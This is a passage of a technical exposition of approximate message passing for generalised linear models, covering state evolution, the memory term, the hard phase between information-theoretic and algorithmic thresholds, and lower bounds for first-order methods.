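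Line 2 uses the labels. Without the label, zⱼ is approximately normal with mean ẑⱼ and variance m. The label shifts this mean, and gⱼ is the shift divided by m. In linear regression with noise variance Δ, gⱼ = (yⱼ − ẑⱼ)/(Δ + m), which is a rescaled residual. For the perceptron, gⱼ is larger in magnitude when the label is less probable given ẑⱼ. With m = 1 and the label +1, gⱼ is 0.06 if ẑⱼ = 2, 0.80 if ẑⱼ = 0 and 2.37 if ẑⱼ = −2.

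Lines 3 and 4 turn the corrections on examples into corrections on weights. Each uᵢ is approximately the true weight wᵢ plus normal noise of variance 1/r, so r is the signal-to-noise ratio from the previous section, now measured from the data.

Line 5 uses the prior to remove some of this noise, one weight at a time. A normal prior gives ŵᵢ = r uᵢ/(1 + r). If every weight is +1 or −1, the formula is ŵᵢ = tanh(r uᵢ). For r = 1.5 and uᵢ = 1, the first formula gives 0.60 and the second gives 0.91. The second estimate is larger because a learner who knows the weight is ±1 can be fairly sure of its sign.

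Most of the computation is in the multiplications by X and Xᵀ, which take about n × d operations each. With 10,000 examples and 10,000 weights, one iteration needs about 200 million multiplications. Rangan's simulations typically needed 10 to 20 iterations, and the number does not grow with the size of the problem. His full version keeps a separate variance for each weight and each output and multiplies by the squared entries of X, which roughly doubles the computation.

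To predict the label of a fresh input x with GAMP, Barbier and colleagues average the label over a normal distribution with mean x·ŵ/√d and variance m. This is more accurate than the plug-in predictor, which applies the rule directly to x·ŵ/√d.

### Why the memory term is needed

In the first iteration, the data matrix X is independent of the estimate ŵ, so each entry of Xŵ/√d is a sum of many independent terms and is close to normal. From the second iteration on, ŵ depends on X, and this argument fails.

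Feng, Venkataramanan and colleagues (2021), in *A unifying tutorial on Approximate Message Passing*, compare the AMP recursion with a toy version that draws a fresh random matrix at every step, so every step is like the first and the errors stay normally distributed. Splitting the training set would imitate this, but with ten iterations, each would use only a tenth of the examples. AMP uses all the examples in every iteration and subtracts the effect of reusing them.

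For GAMP, the size of this effect takes only a few lines to work out. In line 4, the correction gⱼ contributes Xⱼᵢgⱼ/(r√d) to every uᵢ. In line 5, a small change in uᵢ changes ŵᵢ by r Var[wᵢ | uᵢ] times as much. The next iteration then multiplies ŵᵢ by Xⱼᵢ/√d and sums over i. The part of the new output estimate for example j that comes from its own previous correction is therefore

Σᵢ (Xⱼᵢ²/d) × Var[wᵢ | uᵢ] × gⱼ ≈ m gⱼ

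The contributions from other examples have random signs and mostly cancel. The squares Xⱼᵢ² are all positive, so their contributions add up to a term proportional to gⱼ, which the memory term subtracts. Multiplying by Xᵀ creates a similar term proportional to ŵ, and adding ŵ back in line 4 cancels it.

Linear regression with a normal prior shows what happens without the memory term. If GAMP converges, its final estimate is the ridge regression estimate with penalty Δ, which is the posterior mean, as shown in the first section. Without the memory term, the penalty at a fixed point would be Δ + m, which is 0.64 for α = 1 and Δ = 0.25. The iteration would not converge to that estimate either, because with r and m held at their limiting values, the error along some directions grows by a factor of up to 1.8 per step.

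Feng and colleagues point out that AMP's errors are correlated across iterations, even with the memory term, while those of the toy recursion are independent. At any single step, however, the two have the same error distribution.

### State evolution

Because the errors behave like fresh normal noise, one can predict GAMP's accuracy without any data. Suppose the current estimate has overlap q with the teacher, so its error per weight is m = 1 − q. For each training example, zⱼ is then ẑⱼ plus normal noise of variance 1 − q. This is the one-label problem of the previous section, with ẑⱼ in the place of the known part √q V. In line 4, the sum Xᵀg/√d has a signal part, r(wᵢ − ŵᵢ), and a noise part of variance r. Dividing by r and adding ŵᵢ gives wᵢ plus noise of variance 1/r, which is the one-weight problem of the previous section. The two small problems therefore determine the next overlap:

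r = 2α ψ′_label(q), then q_next = 2ψ′_prior(r)

This recursion is called state evolution. The formula for the Bayes-optimal risk also gives the test risk after any number of iterations, with the current q in place of the optimal one.

In linear regression with a normal prior, r = α/(Δ + m) and the new error is 1/(1 + r), so

m_next = 1/(1 + α/(Δ + m))

With α = 1, Δ = 0.25 and m = 1 at the start, the first step gives r = 1/1.25 = 0.8 and m = 1/1.8 = 0.556. Further steps give:

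| Iteration | Error m | Overlap q | Test risk m + Δ | Free-entropy function F(q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.250 | −0.112 |
| 1 | 0.556 | 0.444 | 0.806 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 0.446 | 0.554 | 0.696 | 0.054 |
| 3 | 0.410 | 0.590 | 0.660 | 0.057 |
| 4 | 0.398 | 0.602 | 0.648 | 0.057 |
| 5 | 0.393 | 0.607 | 0.643 | 0.057 |
| Limit | 0.390 | 0.610 | 0.640 | 0.057 |

The limit equals the Bayes-optimal risk found earlier, because setting m_next = m gives the same quadratic equation for m. After the first few steps, each iteration multiplies the distance to the limit by about 0.37, and after five iterations the risk is within half a per cent of the optimum.

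Convergence can be much slower. With no noise and α = 1, the recursion becomes m_next = m/(1 + m), so the error after t iterations is 1/(t + 1). It takes 99 iterations to reduce the error to 0.01, although the Bayes-optimal error is zero.

### One function for the optimum and the algorithm

The last column of the table rises at every step, and this is true in general. State evolution stops when q and r satisfy both of its equations. We obtained the same two equations in the previous section by setting the slopes of F(q, r) to zero, so the fixed points of the algorithm are exactly the stationary points of the free entropy. The Bayes-optimal overlap is the stationary point with the largest F, while GAMP ends at whichever one the recursion reaches from its starting point.

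After the minimum over r, F is a function of q alone. Where its slope is positive, 2αψ′_label(q) is larger than the value of r that would keep q fixed. Barbier and colleagues prove that ψ_prior and ψ_label are convex, so their derivatives never decrease, and the larger r gives a larger q at the next step. GAMP therefore moves uphill on F. It also can't jump over a stationary point, because if q is below a fixed point q₀, the next q is at most the value the recursion gives at q₀, which is q₀ itself.

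Starting from q = 0, GAMP therefore moves up to the first stationary point of F and stays there. If F has only one, as in linear regression with a normal prior, this is the maximum and GAMP is Bayes-optimal. If F has several, GAMP may stop at a lower local maximum, as it does in the hard phase.

### What has to hold for GAMP to be optimal

Rangan only sketched a proof of state evolution for GAMP and deliberately labelled the result a claim. Erwin Bolthausen, a mathematician working on spin glasses, had found the key technique, which Mohsen Bayati and Montanari developed for linear regression. They condition on everything the earlier iterations reveal about the data matrix and show that what remains is still random enough. In 2017, Barbier and colleagues believed the GAMP result but still called it a claim because Rangan's proof was missing steps.

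Feng and colleagues prove a version for GAMP. The entries of X must be independent normal variables, and X must be independent of the starting estimate, the teacher and the noise. The functions in lines 2 and 5 must be Lipschitz, meaning that their slopes are bounded. gⱼ must also be Lipschitz in the teacher's zⱼ, which, taken literally, excludes labels that jump, such as sign(z). The number of iterations must stay fixed as n and d grow.

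Researchers have since relaxed some of these conditions. According to Montanari's review, state evolution also holds for independent entries that are not normally distributed. Some proofs allow the number of iterations to grow as fast as a small power of the problem size.

GAMP reaches the Bayes-optimal risk if state evolution holds, the free-entropy theorem applies, F has a unique maximiser, and the recursion converges to that maximiser. Under these conditions, for any tolerance, there is a number of iterations, independent of d, after which the test risk is within that tolerance of the optimum for all sufficiently large problems. Barbier and colleagues checked the convergence condition by numerical integration for a range of priors and label rules and found large regions of sample sizes where it holds.

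### Where GAMP breaks down

Of these assumptions, the independence of the entries of X is the least likely to hold in practice. The memory term has the right size only if they are independent. In the linear example, with α = 1, Δ = 0.25 and r and m at their limiting values, each iteration is a linear map, so one can follow the error separately along each eigenvector of XᵀX/d. For independent inputs, the eigenvalues lie between 0 and 4, and the error along each eigenvector shrinks by a factor of about 0.61 per iteration, which gives the factor of 0.37 for the squared error seen above. But the error grows along any eigenvector whose eigenvalue is above about 4.25, only slightly outside that range.

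Suppose there are 1,000 examples and 1,000 weights, and every input has mean 0.1 instead of 0. The largest eigenvalue is then about 12, and the error along that direction grows roughly sixfold per iteration. Subtracting the mean from the inputs would fix this case, but correlations between features can also produce large eigenvalues and are harder to remove.

Experiments on realistic matrices confirm the problem. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Estimation in Orthogonally Invariant Generalized Linear Models*, tested GAMP with the label rule |z| on two data matrices from GTEx, a genomics collection, and on synthetic matrices with 1,000 weights and three different distributions of singular values (the square roots of the eigenvalues of XᵀX). GAMP fell well short of the best attainable accuracy. On the GTEx data and one of the synthetic families, its final estimate was worse than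 both its starting estimate and the estimate from plain gradient descent.

Their alternative, generalised vector AMP (GVAMP), applies a function to the singular values of X as well as to the entries of the estimates. Zhang and colleagues prove state evolution for it when the singular vectors are uniformly random and the singular values are arbitrary. In their simulations, it typically converged within ten iterations. On independent normal data, GVAMP had the same fixed points as AMP and reached them faster. But each iteration solves a linear system, so GVAMP first needs something like a singular value decomposition of X, which takes far more computation than GAMP's two multiplications when n and d are large.

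In one experiment that did not meet the theorem's assumptions, GVAMP's measured accuracy still followed the theoretical curve. The unknown weights were the pixels of a 32 × 32 picture of a truck from CIFAR-10, and the data matrix imitated measurements in optical imaging.

GVAMP's Bayes-optimality is less certain than that of GAMP on independent data. Zhang and colleagues prove that GVAMP's fixed points are the solutions of the replica equations for the Bayes-optimal error. Those equations are still a conjecture for most label rules, although there is a proof for linear models whose singular values do not vary too much.

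The label rule |z| causes a separate difficulty because it does not depend on the sign of z. If the weights also have mean zero, q = 0 is a fixed point, and an algorithm that starts there never moves. A random starting estimate has an overlap of only about 1/√d with the teacher, so the number of iterations needed to move away from zero grows with d, and the theorem for a fixed number of iterations does not apply. Barbier and colleagues avoided this by giving the algorithm a very slightly wrong label rule without the symmetry.

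Zhang and colleagues instead start from a spectral estimate, the leading eigenvector of a sum of the matrices xⱼxⱼᵀ weighted by a function of the labels. With enough examples, this estimate can overlap substantially with the teacher. But it depends on X, so the usual proof of state evolution fails, and much of their work is a proof that allows for this dependence.

Finite size is usually a smaller concern. Zhang and colleagues found that GVAMP's accuracy with 1,000 weights, averaged over ten trials, closely followed the limiting prediction. We should expect larger deviations where convergence is slow, as in the noiseless case at α = 1, because small errors in each step accumulate over more iterations.

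GAMP also needs the prior and the label rule, and GVAMP needs the distribution of the singular values as well, which one can compute from the data matrix. Using the wrong functions makes the estimates worse, but their error is still predictable. Feng and colleagues' theorem covers any Lipschitz functions, provided state evolution tracks the signal strength and the noise level separately. With the correct model, a single number is enough because the signal coefficient and the noise variance in line 4 are both r. With a wrong model, the two differ, and the fixed points no longer correspond to the stationary points of F.

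This generality makes AMP useful for analysing other methods. The Lasso is linear regression with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights. If line 5 moves every uᵢ towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero, any fixed point of AMP is a Lasso solution. Bayati and Montanari used this to derive an exact formula for the error of the Lasso on normal inputs. Feng and colleagues extend the approach to other estimators that minimise a convex training loss, including logistic regression, and consider AMP more useful there for proofs than for computing the estimate.

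## What is the hard phase, and where does it begin and end?

Barbier and colleagues define the hard phase as the range of α in which the Bayes-optimal error is strictly below GAMP's error. The two errors can differ because GAMP stops at the first peak of the free-entropy curve F(q), while the highest peak determines the Bayes-optimal risk. In some problems F has two peaks over a range of α, and when the peak at larger q is the higher one, GAMP stops at the lower peak.

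### How one peak overtakes the other

*Disordered Systems Insights on Computational Hardness* (Gamarnik, Moore and Zdeborová, 2022) describes how F typically changes as α grows while the prior and the label rule stay fixed. With few examples, F has one peak, at low q. GAMP reaches it, and its error is high but optimal. At some α, a second peak appears at larger q. It is lower than the first peak initially, so its appearance doesn't change the Bayes-optimal error.

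The posterior probabilities near the two peaks differ by a factor of about e^(d × the difference in height). With d = 1,000 and a difference of 0.01, this factor is about 22,000. Nearly all of the posterior is therefore near the higher peak, and the Bayes-optimal error jumps when the lower peak becomes the higher one. The value of α at which this happens is the information-theoretic threshold, α_IT.

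GAMP's result does not change at α_IT, because the peak at low q still exists and GAMP still stops there. As α grows further, the dip between the peaks moves towards the low peak until the dip and the low peak merge and disappear. From then on, the slope of F is positive all the way to the high peak, and GAMP reaches it. The value of α at which this happens is the algorithmic threshold, α_AMP, and the hard phase is the interval between α_IT and α_AMP. Just above α_AMP, GAMP still needs many iterations, because the slope is close to zero where the low peak used to be.

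One can find both thresholds without plotting F by running state evolution twice, once from q = 0 and once from close to full overlap with the teacher. If the runs end at different overlaps, one compares F at those two points. Zdeborová and Krzakala describe this method for a graph-colouring problem, where one run starts at random and the other from the hidden colouring.

Some problems have a third threshold, α_c. In these problems, q = 0 is a stationary point of F, and GAMP can't leave it until α exceeds α_c. This happens when the labels don't depend on the sign of z. It doesn't happen in the perceptron, which we discuss first.

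### The perceptron with plus-or-minus-one weights

Suppose each of the teacher's d weights is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the label is sign(z), without noise. The teacher is then one of 2^d vectors. A learner with unlimited time could check them all and keep those that fit every label. There are about a million vectors to check for d = 20 and about 10^301 for d = 1,000.

Identifying the teacher requires at least one binary label per one-bit weight, or α ≥ 1. There are at most 2^n patterns of n labels, so if n is less than d, there are more teachers than patterns and the labels can't single out one teacher.

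One label per weight is not enough to identify the teacher, because the labels become partly predictable as the learner sees more of them. The teacher determines the labels completely, so the information they give about it equals the sum of the Bayes-optimal learner's expected logarithmic losses, each measured just before the learner sees the label. The first label is equally likely to take either value, so it gives one bit. At α = 1, the learner can already predict the next label with some confidence, and that label adds only about 0.68 bits. Just below α = 1.249, a label adds about 0.57 bits. The total reaches d bits, enough to identify the teacher, at α_IT ≈ 1.249, an average of 0.80 bits per label.

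*Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) quotes an older estimate of 1.245 for the same threshold. It explains that exponentially many weight vectors fit all the labels below the threshold, and typically only the teacher does above it.

To find where GAMP stops, we need the two equations of state evolution. For the label sign(z), the first of them becomes

r = α M(q) / (π √(1 − q²))

Here M(q) is the average of 1/Φ(u) over a normal variable u with mean 0 and variance q/(1 + q), and Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below u. M(q) rises slowly, from 2 at q = 0 to about 3.2 at q = 1. For weights of ±1 the second equation is

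q = E[tanh(r + √r Z)]

with Z standard normal. One can now choose r, compute q from the second equation, and solve the first for the α at which this q is stationary. For r = 1, 2 and 3, this gives q = 0.55, 0.77 and 0.88, and α = 0.98, 1.37 and 1.49. The required α reaches a maximum of 1.493 near q = 0.89 and then falls again, to 1.37 at q = 0.96 and 1.23 at q = 0.98.

For every α below 1.493, there are two stationary points with q < 1. The one at smaller q is a peak, where GAMP stops, and the other is a dip. At α = 1.35, the peak is at q = 0.76 and the dip is at q = 0.96. The point q = 1, where the learner knows the teacher, is also a peak. Above 1.493, q = 1 is the only stationary point, so α_AMP ≈ 1.493.

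An overlap of q gives a classification error of arccos(√q)/π, which is the angle between the learner's weight vector and the teacher's, divided by π.

In the table, the height of the low peak is F + ln 2, converted to bits. When this height is positive, it is 1/d times the base-2 logarithm of the number of vectors that fit the labels. The peak at q = 1 always has height 0 on this scale because it represents a single vector, the teacher.

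| Examples per weight, α | Overlap at the low peak | Height of the low peak (bits per weight) | GAMP's error | Bayes-optimal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 23% | 23% |
| 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 19% | 19% |
| 1.35 | 0.76 | −0.05 | 16% | 0% |
| 1.45 | 0.83 | −0.10 | 14% | 0% |
| 1.50 | no low peak | none | 0% | 0% |

At α = 1, about 2^(0.16d) weight vectors fit the labels, only one of which is the teacher. At α = 1.249 the exponent reaches zero, and the Bayes-optimal error drops from about 19 per cent to zero. GAMP's error falls smoothly to about 11 per cent just below α = 1.493, then drops to zero. The hard phase lies between these two values of α, which for 1,000 weights means training sets of about 1,250 to 1,490 examples.

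Inside the hard phase, a learner given the right answer could quickly check it by comparing its predictions with the n labels. A good enough hint would also let the learner reach the answer. At α = 1.35, state evolution converges to 1 from any starting overlap above the dip at 0.96, but to 0.76 from any starting overlap below it.

Predicting well and finding a vector that fits the labels are different tasks. Below α = 1.249, GAMP predicts as well as any method can, but its estimate is an average over many vectors, not one of them. According to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*, at least four algorithms find a vector that fits the labels when α is outside a window from about 1.0 to 1.5. The part of this window below 1.249 is outside the hard phase. Gamarnik and colleagues describe a similar situation more generally. Just below α_IT, there can be a range of α where AMP makes optimal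 estimates, but researchers conjecture that sampling from the posterior is computationally hard.

Physicists had calculated both numbers before anyone connected them with an efficient algorithm. Barbier and colleagues recount that one early paper located the end of the low peak at 1.493 but gave it no algorithmic meaning. Another argued that obstructing states persist up to at least 1.628, and its authors expected algorithms that sample weight vectors at random to fail below that value. Sporre, in *Unrealizable Learning in Binary Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, puts the end of these states at 1.67, using a calculation that allows for replica symmetry breaking.

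Gamarnik and colleagues explain why GAMP succeeds earlier. In the hard phase, the low peak has a negative height in the table, so it does not correspond to any real set of vectors that fit the labels. Describing the obstructing states correctly requires replica symmetry breaking. Those states stop algorithms that move step by step from one candidate vector to another, such as Monte Carlo sampling. GAMP instead updates averages over the weights, and state evolution, with its replica-symmetric formula, describes its error exactly.

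### Labels that do not depend on the sign

When the weights have mean zero and the label is the same for z and −z, GAMP starts at the fixed point q = 0. It leaves that point only if a tiny overlap grows rather than shrinks, which a short calculation can determine.

Let ẑ be the learner's small estimate of z. Before the label arrives, the density of z is proportional to e^(−z²/2)(1 + ẑz), to first order in ẑ. The label multiplies this density by a function that is symmetric in z. The mean of z therefore becomes ẑ E[z² | y], and the correction is

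g ≈ ẑ E[z² − 1 | y]

The variance of ẑ is q, so the average of g² is qC, where

C = E_y[ (E[z² − 1 | y])² ]

This number measures how much a label reveals about the size of z. State evolution then gives r ≈ αCq. For weights with mean 0 and variance 1, the next overlap is approximately r, so

q_next ≈ αC q

A small overlap grows if αC > 1 and dies out otherwise, which gives α_c = 1/C.

The sign-less rule y = |z| is a real-valued version of the phase-retrieval problem in optics, where detectors record the intensity of light but not its phase. The label determines z² exactly, so C is the average of (z² − 1)². For a standard normal z, E[z²] = 1 and E[z⁴] = 3, so C = 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 and α_c = 1/2.

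The prior enters this calculation only through its mean and variance, so sparsity cannot lower α_c. Barbier and colleagues studied sparse weights with a Gauss-Bernoulli prior, under which a fraction ρ of the weights are normally distributed and the rest are zero. Without noise, the optimal learner recovers the weights, up to a common sign, whenever α > ρ. Ordinary compressed sensing, where the learner sees z itself, has the same threshold. The thresholds match because a learner could try all 2ⁿ combinations of signs and solve a compressed-sensing problem for each. Only the true signs, or all of them reversed, would lead to a solution.

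GAMP's threshold changes much more. In compressed sensing, α_AMP tends to zero along with ρ. In the sign-less problem, GAMP needs α > 1/2 to do better than a guess made without data, however sparse the weights are. When one weight in ten is non-zero and α = 0.3, the data determine the weights, but GAMP does no better than that guess. When half the weights are non-zero, α_IT is 0.5 and α_AMP is about 0.90.

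The thresholds come in a different order for dense normal weights. Neither GAMP nor the optimal learner learns anything up to α = 1/2. Between 1/2 and 1, both learn the weights partially and equally well. Exact recovery becomes possible at α_IT = 1, and GAMP achieves it from α_AMP ≈ 1.128. The hard phase between these two values is narrow, and without noise a lattice-based method recovers the weights there in polynomial time, as a later section discusses.

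The theorem behind state evolution did not originally cover the slow escape from q = 0. Chen, Shen and Xu (2026) covered it for dense weights in *Approximate Message Passing with Random Initialization for Phase Retrieval*. They start AMP from a random vector, whose correlation with the teacher is of order 1/√d, and prove that AMP passes both thresholds, 1/2 and about 1.13.

In the proof, the correlation grows by a factor of about √(2α) per iteration, which agrees with the factor of 2α for q above because q behaves like the square of the correlation. In the first iterations, random fluctuations are as large as the signal and are amplified with it. With a million weights and α = 1, the correlation takes roughly 20 iterations to grow from 1/1,000 to order one. Between the thresholds, it settles at a constant, which approaches 0.92 as α nears 1.13. Above α = 1.13, AMP reaches any fixed accuracy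 in a number of iterations that grows like log n. The proof assumes normal inputs, but Chen and colleagues found the same transitions in simulations with random ±1 inputs.

The symmetric door is a classification rule with the same symmetry. The label is +1 if |z| exceeds a constant K and −1 otherwise, and the weights are again ±1. Barbier and colleagues choose K ≈ 0.6745, so that both labels are equally common. Each label then removes half the remaining vectors, so the peak at q = 0 has height 1 − α on the scale used in the table. The peak reaches zero at α = 1, so α_IT is exactly 1, the minimum from the counting argument.

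This efficiency makes learning harder for GAMP. The average of z² is about 1.86 when the label is +1 and 0.14 when it is −1, so E[z² − 1 | y] is ±0.86, which gives C ≈ 0.735 and α_c ≈ 1.36. The optimal learner predicts perfectly once α exceeds 1, but GAMP is wrong half the time until α reaches 1.36. Between 1.36 and α_AMP ≈ 1.566, GAMP beats chance but makes errors, and above α_AMP it makes none. Barbier and colleagues conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm beats guessing below α_c in problems of this type.

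The ReLU rule y = max(0, z) is another case where extra information lowers the algorithm's threshold but not the optimal learner's. About half the labels equal z, and the rest are zero, which shows only that z is not positive. For Gauss-Bernoulli weights, α_IT is 2ρ, twice its value in compressed sensing and the same as if the zero labels were discarded. GAMP's threshold is less than twice its value in compressed sensing, so the zero labels do help it. With a fifth of the weights non-zero, α_IT is 0.4 and α_AMP is about 0.589.

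| Label rule | Weights | α_c | α_IT | α_AMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sign(z) | ±1 | none | 1.249 | 1.493 |
| Symmetric door, K ≈ 0.6745 | ±1 | 1.36 | 1 | 1.566 |
| \|z\| | normal | 0.5 | 1 | 1.128 |
| \|z\| | half zero, half normal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| max(0, z) | four fifths zero, the rest normal | none | 0.4 | 0.589 |

### The comparison with supercooled water

Physicists call a jump of this kind a first-order phase transition, like the freezing of water. Very pure water can stay liquid below 0 °C. Ice would be more stable, but a tiny crystal's surface raises the energy more than its interior lowers it, so the crystal tends to melt again. The liquid is then metastable, meaning that it is stable against small disturbances but is not the most stable state.

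In the learning problem, increasing α is like cooling. The peak at low q corresponds to the liquid and the peak at high q to the ice. α_IT corresponds to the freezing point, and α_AMP to the point beyond which the liquid can no longer exist. *Statistical physics-based reconstruction in compressed sensing* (2011) compares a message-passing algorithm in the hard phase to a supercooled liquid that fails to crystallise.

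The comparison suggested a remedy, because supercooled water freezes quickly around a crystal dropped into it. *Probabilistic Reconstruction in Compressed Sensing* (2012) lists three things an algorithm needs to escape in the same way: a higher peak of the free entropy, a part of the system that is already in the better state, and an interaction through which this part can grow.

Compressed sensing can supply all three because the experimenter designs the data matrix. The experimenter divides the weights into blocks and takes extra measurements of the first block, the seed. *Approximate message-passing with spatially coupled structured operators* (2013) explains that the seed needs more than α_AMP measurements per weight, while the other blocks need only slightly more than ρ. The algorithm solves the seed first, and the solution then spreads from block to block because some measurements involve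 weights from neighbouring blocks. If one block in twenty has 0.6 measurements per weight and the rest have 0.3, the average is only 0.315.

This method, called spatial coupling, is consistent with the thresholds above because they assume a matrix of independent entries. A learner who can't choose the training inputs can't use it. With independent inputs there is also no equivalent of a local crystal, because every example involves every weight and no group of weights is closer together than any other. In real water, a crystal eventually forms by chance, after a time that doesn't depend on how much water there is. Zdeborová and Krzakala explain that in the learning problem, neither message passing nor Monte Carlo sampling finds the better state from a random start in less than exponential time.

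### Problems without a hard phase

The perceptron has no hard phase if its weights are normally distributed. The first equation of state evolution is the same as for ±1 weights, but the second becomes q = r/(1 + r). Combining the two gives the α at which a given q is stationary:

α = π q √((1 + q)/(1 − q)) / M(q)

The square root grows without limit as q approaches 1, while M(q) never exceeds about 3.2. The right-hand side therefore rises steadily from zero to infinity. Each α has exactly one stationary q, so F has a single peak, and GAMP reaches it.

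The test error then falls smoothly, from about 25 per cent at α = 1 to 21 per cent at 1.5, 17 per cent at 2, 10 per cent at 4 and 4 per cent at 10. With ±1 weights the error is only slightly lower up to α = 1, where it is 23 per cent. But ±1 weights contain a finite amount of information, so the error can reach zero. A real-valued weight contains infinitely many bits, which a finite number of binary labels per weight cannot supply.

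Barbier and colleagues found the same smooth behaviour for the perceptron with Gauss-Bernoulli weights. In their example a fifth of the weights are non-zero, and GAMP is optimal for every α. *Learning curves for the multi-class teacher-student perceptron* (2022) reports the same contrast with three classes instead of two. With ±1 teacher weights, the optimal error drops abruptly and AMP needs more data to make the same drop, whereas with normal weights AMP is optimal throughout.

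Continuous weights can also produce jumps. In the sign-less problem, dense normal weights are enough, because labels without noise can convey unlimited information. *Periodic Readout Induces a First-Order Generalization Transition in a Quantum Perceptron* (2026) gives another example, with a label rule that is periodic in z. Once a parameter of this rule passes a critical value, the learning curve becomes S-shaped and the optimal overlap jumps. Strong enough noise can remove a jump, as Sporre found for the ±1 perceptron.

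A transition can also be continuous, meaning that the overlap grows from zero without a jump once α passes α_c. In that case α_IT and α_AMP coincide and there is no hard phase. Gamarnik and colleagues give the example of finding two communities of equal size in a random network. With more than four communities, the transition becomes discontinuous and a hard phase appears. Zdeborová and Krzakala know of no general way to tell which kind of transition a problem has without calculating the full free-entropy curve.

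## Is the barrier proved for every first-order method?

*The estimation error of general first order methods* (Celentano, Montanari and Wu, 2020) proves that, on random inputs and for any fixed number of iterations, no algorithm in a large class has a lower error than GAMP after the same number of iterations. Without this result, GAMP's failure in the hard phase would leave open whether a similar algorithm, such as gradient descent on a well-chosen loss, could predict better. For iteration counts that grow with the size of the problem, theorists have only partial results.

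Lower bounds for first-order methods go back to Arkadi Nemirovsky and David Yudin, who in 1983 bounded how close t gradient steps can get to the minimum of the training loss. For smooth convex losses, the gap in loss shrinks like 1/t² at best. Their bounds are for the worst-case loss function and cover only the training loss, whereas the question for learning from random data is how far the learned weights are from the teacher's.

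### Which algorithms belong to the class

A general first-order method stores vectors of two kinds: vectors u with one entry per training example, and vectors v with one entry per weight. It starts from v¹ = XᵀF₀(y), where y is the vector of labels, and then alternates between

uᵗ = X Gₜ(v¹, …, vᵗ) + G′ₜ(u¹, …, uᵗ⁻¹; y)

vᵗ⁺¹ = Xᵀ Fₜ(u¹, …, uᵗ; y) + F′ₜ(v¹, …, vᵗ)

The designer can choose any functions F, F′, G and G′ that act row by row, and may change them at every iteration. The new entry for example j can depend on the label yⱼ and on that example's earlier entries, but not on other examples. After t iterations, the estimate of weight i is any function of the i-th entries of v¹ to vᵗ. The functions may also use extra numbers attached to each row, such as random numbers or a hint about the teacher.

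Proximal gradient descent, a standard way to minimise a training loss with a penalty, has this form. Suppose the loss is the sum of ℓ(yⱼ, ẑⱼ) over the examples plus the sum of Ω(wᵢ) over the weights. One step with step size γ is:

1. ẑ = Xw/√d
2. sⱼ = the slope of ℓ(yⱼ, ẑⱼ) with respect to ẑⱼ
3. a = w − γ Xᵀs/√d
4. wᵢ = the number b that minimises ½(aᵢ − b)² + γ Ω(b)

Lines 1 and 3 multiply by X and Xᵀ, and lines 2 and 4 act row by row. Without a penalty, line 4 leaves *a* unchanged and the algorithm is ordinary gradient descent. With the Lasso penalty, line 4 moves each weight towards zero by a fixed amount. The loss does not have to be convex.

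Accelerated gradient methods belong to the class because its functions can use earlier iterates. Mirror descent, which takes its gradient steps on transformed weights, belongs if the transformation acts on each weight separately. The class also includes non-linear power iteration, which looks for a sparse direction in the data by repeatedly multiplying by XᵀX and shrinking small entries. It includes GAMP, whose memory term is a multiple of an earlier vector, and message-passing algorithms built on replica symmetry breaking. In 2019 Fabrizio Antenucci and co-workers observed that these last algorithms do no better than ordinary AMP, and the theorem of Celentano and colleagues explains why.

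### The lower bound

In the notation of the earlier sections, let m₀ be the prior variance of a weight, and define

1/τ²ₜ₊₁ = (α/mₜ) × E[ (E[W | y, V])² ]

mₜ₊₁ = mmse(τ²ₜ₊₁)

The theorem for regression is that, in the proportional limit, no general first-order method has a squared error per weight below mₜ = mmse(τ²ₜ) after t iterations.

These equations are state evolution in different notation. Here 1/τ² is the signal-to-noise ratio r, m is 1 − q, and V and W are the known and unknown parts of z, as before. E[W | y, V] is the learner's best guess of W given V and the label y. Its mean square is 0 if the labels give no information about W and 1 if they determine it. In the second equation, mmse(τ²) is the smallest possible mean squared error in the one-weight problem with noise variance τ².

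GAMP comes arbitrarily close to the bound. In the linear regression example with α = 1 and noise variance 0.25, every first-order method therefore has an error of at least 0.556 after one iteration, 0.446 after two and 0.410 after three.

The bound for one iteration takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose the weights have mean zero. The method can compute XᵀF(y)/√d for some function F. Each input entry Xⱼᵢ contains a small multiple of zⱼ, namely wᵢzⱼ/√d, and the rest of it is independent of the label. Entry i of the result is therefore α E[zF(y)] wᵢ plus normal noise of variance α E[F(y)²], and the signal-to-noise ratio is

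α E[zF(y)]² / E[F(y)²] ≤ α E[ (E[z | y])² ]

by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The two sides are equal if F(y) is proportional to E[z | y], which is the function GAMP uses in its first iteration.

In the ±1 perceptron at α = 1.35, state evolution stops at an overlap of 0.76, so the squared error of every first-order method stays above 0.24. Weights whose correlation ρ with the teacher satisfies ρ² > 0.76 can be rescaled to have a squared error of 1 − ρ², which is below 0.24, so no first-order method can find them. The classification error arccos(ρ)/π of every first-order method is therefore at least 16 per cent, while the Bayes-optimal error is zero.

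The theorem also limits the gain from designing a better training loss. If proximal gradient descent comes within any given tolerance of the minimiser in a number of steps that does not grow with d, the bound applies to the minimiser too. No loss and penalty that meet this condition can therefore beat GAMP.

Celentano and colleagues assume independent normal inputs and row functions with bounded slopes. The label rule can be discontinuous, so their result covers the perceptron. *Statistically Optimal First Order Algorithms* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) extends the result to inputs with independent, identically distributed entries with mean zero and a finite fourth moment. For normal inputs, it also allows functions that act on a whole vector instead of row by row.

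They compared the bound with simulations of phase retrieval, using 400 weights, 600 or 1,000 examples, and the same spectral starting point for every algorithm. Averaged over 50 trials, AMP matched the predicted optimum at each of the first ten iterations. Gradient descent and two other first-order methods did much worse, even though the step size of gradient descent had been tuned by trial and error. So an ordinary method can fall far short of the bound. The prox-linear algorithm came close to the bound at 1,000 examples, but the bound does not cover it because each step solves an optimisation problem. Ten of its steps took 59 seconds, compared with 0.02 seconds for AMP.

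### Two ways to prove it

Both proofs first turn an arbitrary first-order method into an AMP algorithm. With suitably chosen functions, the AMP iterates differ from the method's iterates only by memory terms and other functions of earlier iterates, all computed row by row. One can therefore recover the method's iterates from the AMP run with no additional multiplications by X. State evolution then predicts the error of every method in the class, and the last step is to find the AMP algorithm with the lowest predicted error.

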